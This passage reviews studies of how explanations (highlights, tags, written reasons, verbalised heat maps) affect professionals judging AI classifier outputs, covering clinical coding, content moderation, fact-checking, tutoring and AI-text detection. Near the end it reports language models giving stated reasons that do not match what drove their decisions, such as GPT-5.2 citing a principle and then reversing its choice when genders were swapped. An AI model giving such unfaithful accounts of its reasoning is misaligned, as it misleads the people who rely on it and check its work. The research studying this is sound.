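Suggestions can save a lot of time even when they come without explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 participants coded 20 notes each, half of them with a list of five to seven suggested codes. On longer notes, the list cut the median time by about two minutes, or 46%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on longer notes and from 60% to 70% on shorter ones, but neither gain was statistically significant. A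 trial that compares explained suggestions with unaided work therefore can't show what the explanations added. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a 2026 study with 17 clinical research staff, also compared AI assistance with unaided review.

The most favourable result comes from *MKE-Coder* (2025), a system that works much like a rationale model. It retrieves sentences from a Chinese patient record as evidence for each possible code, discards unreliable evidence, and judges the code from what remains. Two novice and two intermediate coders worked through 100 records in three ways, with three-week breaks in between: using MKE-Coder's suggestions with the evidence, using another model's suggestions without evidence, and working without help.

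| Coders | Accuracy: MKE-Coder against the other model | Accuracy: MKE-Coder against no help | Speed: MKE-Coder against the other model | Speed: MKE-Coder against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +6.66% | +8.65% | +26% | +34% |
| Intermediate | +3.30% | +3.35% | +33% | +37% |

For both groups, the other model's suggestions brought much smaller gains over working unaided. The evidence may explain the difference, but so may MKE-Coder's higher accuracy (74.3% against 68.5% in the researchers' own comparison). Separating the two effects would require an experiment that shows the same suggestions with and without the evidence. With only two people in each group, one unusually fast coder could change the result.

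The intermediate coders judged that almost half of the evidence sets fully supported the suggested code and that fewer than 4% gave no useful support. When the evidence fully supported a code, they could skip the rest of the record, which probably explains much of the time saved. But a coder who did so would miss anything in the rest of the record that contradicted the code. Coders also said that seeing the evidence made them more tolerant of the system's mistakes. That tolerance may be reasonable, but it does not clearly benefit the hospital.

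### How far the evidence on professionals goes

| Study | Professionals | Classifier | Explanation | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stites and colleagues, excerpts | 14 | machine learning of unstated type; rules | highlights kept from the correct decision | checking one decision |
| Stites and colleagues, full documents | 7 | rules | rules and the terms that triggered them | checking one decision |
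| Suh and colleagues | not stated | neural network | LIME and SHAP highlights | finding flaws, informally |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 11 | decision trees | ranked file features | checking one decision, in live use |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 248 surveyed, 24 interviewed | none | sample dashboards and written explanations | preferences only |
| Rajhans | 12, plus 12 students | fixed template | four formats, no highlights | checking one decision |
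| Dai and colleagues | 10 | deep networks | attention highlights with one of three models | time and satisfaction when checking codes |
| *MKE-Coder* | 4 | deep network | retrieved sentences | checking codes |

Only two of these studies showed professionals highlights computed from a deep text classifier. One measured no decisions, and the other combined the highlights with the least accurate model. The best evidence that highlights can make experts miss things comes from an experiment in which the highlights did not explain the label. So these studies can't show whether faithful heat maps of a deep classifier improve or damage professional decisions.

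These studies provide even less evidence about the other uses. No study had professionals predict what a classifier would do with a new document. The evidence on finding flaws consists of remarks made during demonstrations. Sandia added the explanation tool partly because its security analysts have to justify calling a file malicious, but the researchers did not examine whether the tool improved those justifications.

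The missing experiment would be larger than any of these, but feasible for emails or short posts, though not for 100-page documents. Suppose analysts accept 30% of wrong labels without a heat map and 45% with one. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting that difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, which takes about 160 wrong labels in each condition. If the classifier is 90% accurate, that means 1,600 documents per condition, or about 133 in total for each of 24 analysts who work in both. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

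Researchers could save time by selecting documents that the classifier is known to mislabel. These would come with genuine heat maps, unlike labels that experimenters reverse by hand. But analysts would see mistakes more often than they do at work, and people are more likely to miss rare things. A third of the suggestions in Sandia's first experiment were wrong. Stites and colleagues warn that reviewers may find errors harder to notice as models improve and mistakes become rarer, so an experiment with many errors could make analysts look more vigilant than they would be with a better classifier.

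## Structured and written explanations compared with highlighting

Defenders and critics of heat maps mostly argue about whether a map highlights the right words. A third position is that highlighting is the wrong form of explanation even when the words are right, because analysts still have to connect them to a rule or a reason. If a heat map colours every word of the post "immigrants are parasites", a moderator can see that the words mattered but still has to work out which rule the post breaks.

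*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) uses this post to show two ways of supplying the link. A generic explanation states the rule against dehumanising speech, with the same wording for every post that breaks it. A structured explanation tags "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Earlier researchers had argued that an explanation of abuse should identify at least the intent, the abusive words and the target, but a heat map gives only the words.

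### Tags that connect words to a rule

Calabrese and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts: 800 without an explanation, 800 with the text of the rule and 800 with tagged passages. The order of the three blocks varied between moderators.

| Explanation | Average change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | No clear change | Moderators who got slower |
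|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | +0.02 s (not significant) | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged passages | −1.34 s | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, and the tags saved 7.4% of that time, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The text of the rule saved no time, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, and 60% said they had consistently used them, compared with 8% for the rule text.

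All three moderators who slowed down with the tags had seen them in their first block. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said that the posts differed from those they usually review, so some of the early slowness may have come from unfamiliar material. The balanced order should largely cancel out this effect in the average, but the effect makes individual results less reliable.

Even wrong tags did not make moderators less accurate. In each block, 10% of the posts broke no rule although the explanation indicated a violation, and another 10% broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. Professional moderators therefore made about 2,000 judgements of wrongly flagged posts for each type of explanation, far more than in any of the analyst studies described earlier. But no explanation marked a harmful post as acceptable, whereas the document reviewers at Sandia were misled by wrong "unclassified"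 labels.

Calabrese and colleagues used tags written by people because the best program then available for the task had an F1 score of only 53, and they thought that so many errors would hide the effect of a good explanation. They also edited the deliberate mistakes to make them less obvious. Their result therefore shows what an ideal explanation could do rather than what a classifier's own explanation would do. The experiment shows that tagged passages are better than no explanation, but it had no condition in which moderators saw the same passages highlighted without tags, so some of the time saved could have come from the highlighting alone.

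In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested machine-generated tags. GPT-4o annotated the training posts, and a smaller model learned from these annotations to tag new ones. One hundred crowd workers then judged about 63 posts each.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Time per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 s |
| Tags for the groups mentioned | 68% | 34 s |
| Tags for the intent, such as "threat" | 79% | 33 s |
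| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 s |

Marking what a post was doing raised accuracy by 12 points, while marking who it was about hardly helped. This supports the idea that readers need to see how a post connects to the rule more than they need its important words pointed out. Unlike the Snapchat moderators, the crowd workers became slower and more accurate, plausibly because professionals already know what counts as a threat and can use a tag to confirm it quickly, whereas untrained people learn from the tag.

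A person who sees the intent tag "threat" beside a phrase also effectively gets a second opinion on the whole post. The experiment included only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed in an earlier screening, so the tags may have been better than those a live system would produce.

### Written reasons for journalists and tutors

A written explanation can state the connection directly and use facts that are not in the document. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared written reasons with highlights in an experiment with 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Each person rated the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI system's rating. One group saw only the rating. Another also saw a readability score and highlights, with one colour for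 evidence about truthfulness and another for emotional language. A third saw the rating and a short written justification. The researchers marked the highlights by hand, and people also wrote the justifications.

The simulated system was wrong about two of the eight items, so its accuracy was 75%. With its help, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, higher than the system's own, while the journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written reasons helped the crowd workers most and brought them close to the journalists' level. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowd workers in the groups with highlights, but not in the groups with written reasons.

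This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only nine journalists saw the highlights and ten saw the written reasons. With so few people, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Sun cites the experiment as showing that written explanations let lay people match professional journalists, but a sample of ten journalists is too small to establish that. The written reasons could also draw on outside sources, such as fact-checking websites, while the highlights could only point to words already in the article. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra facts rather than the written form.

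Both kinds of explanation increased the crowd workers' trust in the system. Crowd workers and journalists both agreed with the system less when it was wrong than when it was right, but the crowd workers still followed its wrong predictions much more than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues warn that explanations can lead crowd workers to trust wrong predictions blindly. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, one for a clearly true item and one for a clearly false one, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler errors.

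A tutoring experiment separates the effects of highlights and written reasons more clearly. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied the labels, the written reasons and the highlights. Everyone worked in all five conditions, each with 20 responses, four of which GPT-4 had labelled wrongly. The table gives averages over both groups.

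| What people saw | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Label | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Label and written reason | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label and both | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (accepting a wrong label) and reduced under-reliance (rejecting a correct one). Highlights had no significant effect on either. Most of the harm came from the label itself. People got 53% of the difficult cases wrong without help and 71% with the label, and the written reason added about six more points.

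Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. The written reason lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points through over-reliance and raised it by about 2.7 points by leading people to accept correct labels they would otherwise have rejected. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, written reasons would lower their overall accuracy once the model was right less than about two thirds of the time.

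People also needed 10 to 13 seconds per response with any kind of explanation, compared with about six or seven with the label alone. The highlights took at least as long as the written reasons, although supporters of highlighting usually present it as quicker.

Without help, the professionally trained tutors were no more accurate than the crowd workers. With highlights, they did worse because they more often overrode correct labels. The journalists, by contrast, were clearly better than lay people at the task. A job title may therefore matter less than whether the person can do the task well without the classifier.

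GPT-4 produced the highlights by selecting the parts of the response that it classified as meeting the standard for good praise. They were not attribution scores, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting a language model's stated reasons. It can't show how a faithful heat map would have performed.

People judging machine translations showed a similar pattern. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) found more over-reliance with a language model's written explanations than with highlighted errors (13.3% versus 10.0%), but less under-reliance (18.1% versus 25.6%). Over-reliance was lower still with a table of questions and answers (7.8%) and with a translation back into the original language (7.2%). The table also had the lowest under-reliance, at 15.3%. The table and the back-translation let people check the translation themselves instead of giving them an argument for a verdict,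 which may be why over-reliance was lower.

Sun suggests that written explanations in automated fact-checking could describe why the model is uncertain instead of defending its verdict, and expects this to reduce over-reliance. A fact-checker might then read that two sources disagree about a date, which is more useful for deciding what to look up than a fluent argument that the claim is false.

### What readers prefer

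Readers often like written reasons much more than highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with a written explanation and a heat map to show why it was fake or genuine. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (heat map much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

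| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

For example, one review describes the product as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The written explanation includes this contradiction. A heat map can colour "daughter" and "son", but it cannot show that the two statements conflict. Participants found the coloured words arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight saying why it was relevant.

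The preference is clear, but the comparison is weak evidence of which explanation was more accurate. The heat maps came from one classifier, through layer-wise relevance propagation, while ChatGPT both labelled the reviews and wrote the explanations, so the two explained different models. Naveed and colleagues measured how helpful people found the explanations, but did not test whether the explanations were faithful or led to better decisions. ChatGPT labelled every review correctly, so nobody saw a persuasive reason for a wrong label. Participants' ratings of satisfaction and ease of understanding were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the first five rows of the table are closer to one general opinion than to five separate findings.

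Naveed and colleagues also designed the written explanations to appeal to these readers. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and built the answers into ChatGPT's instructions. The final prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". But several of the interviewees' rules turned out to be unreliable. One interviewee believed that fake reviews are long and polished, then learned during the interview that many are not. An explanation that repeats such a rule will sound right to people who already believe it, even if the rule is false or the model didn't use it.

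Naveed and colleagues recognise this tension and propose two standards for an explanation. It should make the model's decision checkable, and it should connect that decision to evidence a person can assess. The contradiction about the presents meets the second standard even if ChatGPT never used it. That may be enough for an analyst checking one label but not for a developer looking for flaws.

### Putting a heat map into words

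One way to combine the two forms is to compute attribution scores and then describe them in sentences. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, did this for BERT classifiers of film reviews and news topics, using integrated gradients. In one version, a program selected the most important words and phrases and inserted them into sentence templates. In the other, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score in brackets after each word and wrote a description. Ten people trained in computational linguistics then tried to guess BERT's label from the text and one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how easy each explanation was to understand.

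| Explanation | Film reviews: correct guesses | Film reviews, BERT wrong: correct guesses | News: correct guesses | Ease of understanding, films and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 91% | 74% | 80% | 4.4 and 5.0 |
| Fixed sentences | 88% | 64% | 80% | 4.7 and 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 description | 94% | 85% | 78% | 5.9 and 5.8 |

The GPT-3.5 descriptions got the highest ratings on both tasks, but they helped people guess the label only for film reviews. On news topics, people guessed slightly less accurately with the descriptions than with the heat map, even though they found the descriptions easier to understand. High ratings were again a poor measure of how much people had learned about the classifier.

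The descriptions also misrepresented the scores. GPT-3.5 described some of the lowest-scoring words as important, and in one film review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in all of the news descriptions but in only 72.5% of the film review descriptions, where it often treated them as negative sentiment. It also added associations between words and topics that were not in the scores. Readers liked these associations, but they might have had nothing to do with BERT.

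The fixed sentences avoid these errors because a program copies the words and scores directly. That makes them faithful to the heat map, but not necessarily to the classifier. If the map is wrong, the sentence repeats the mistake in a form that is easier to believe. A sentence also cannot recover what the scores leave out. In the invented "not bad" example, a fixed sentence based on the Shapley values would report that "not" was important and "bad" was not. A language model might instead write that "not bad" is mild praise. That is true in English and happens to be true of that classifier, but the language model would write the same thing about a classifier that reacted only to "not".

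### Whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour

When a language model is itself the classifier, it can give reasons for its own label. A reader can't see whether those reasons are the real ones, so researchers test whether they predict what the model does next. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used a test with three steps:

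1. The model labels a text.
2. It makes the smallest edit that it thinks would change its label.
3. It labels the edited text.

If the label doesn't change, the model was wrong about what its decision depended on. On film reviews, the smallest models in two open families changed their own label only 4% and 12% of the time, while the largest, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did so 89% and 87% of the time. These models are all old by late 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

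A successful edit is only limited evidence of what determined the original label. A model can change "dull" to "engaging" because it has learned what favourable reviews look like, even if it can't identify which word determined that label. Still, an edit is easier to check than a paragraph of reasons, because an analyst can run the classifier again on the edited text.

Asking a model for reasons first can make its explanations look better than they are. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to list the words that had caused the label and then edit only those. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose from 43% to 60%, but the share that changed the label fell from 92% to 82%, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. Some other models, however, changed their label more often in this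 condition.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports more favourable results. Across 18 models, a model's stated reasons helped other models predict its decisions, closing 11% to 37% of the gap between their accuracy without the reasons and perfect accuracy. Reasons from the model itself were also more useful than reasons a different model wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, and that having a separate language model write the explanations, as a tool might do for an older classifier, loses part of the benefit.

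The benefit was 43% for predicting diabetes from a few facts about a patient but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A moderator who read the first explanation would have expected the car to stay on course again. Most of the test cases came from tables of data turned into sentences, so the figures may not hold for emails or posts. Moderation decisions may be closer to the dilemmas than to the diabetes cases.

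*From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether such reasons can be tested in the usual way. A language model may give different labels and reasons when given the same text twice, and asking it for reasons can make its answers less accurate. The first problem seems manageable. For two open models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that randomness alone would have limited the benefit to 78% and 91%, but the actual benefit was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had another cause. Because of the second problem, developers should measure a classifier's accuracy with the request for reasons included, since analysts will use that version.

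### Telling phrases in an AI-text detector

Pangram, which sells a detector of AI-written text, provides an explanation alongside its classifier that does not come from the classifier. The detector is a language model fine-tuned to classify documents. Pangram's AI Phrases feature gives users information about phrases that are more common in AI-written text than in human writing, but Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) state in *Seeing in Pangram Space* that the detector does not directly use these phrases as features.

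The phrases can be accurate and useful as general information. If they really are far more common in AI text, a teacher who finds ten of them in an essay has some independent evidence. But the teacher may mistake them for the detector's reasons. A student who shows that each phrase is ordinary in their field would then seem to have answered the accusation, although the detector might have given the same score without any of them. The detector may also respond to some of the phrases, because it processes the whole text, even though nobody programmed it to look for them.

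Masrour and colleagues investigated what the detector does use, partly to prevent shortcuts. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside the network at different depths. After the second layer, the classifiers separated human from AI text with 83% accuracy, which is consistent with word counts being a reasonable baseline for this task. By layer 24, accuracy on the small test set was 100%. The internal numbers could also be used to identify which of six families of language models had written a text, with up to 91% accuracy, although the detector was trained without labels for this. The network had therefore learned distinctions that a list of common phrases doesn't describe.

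This research shows what information the network contains, but not which part of that information determined the score for a particular essay. To get closer to an answer, the teacher could reword the listed phrases and run the detector again. If the score hardly changed, the phrases would not accurately explain why the detector flagged the essay.
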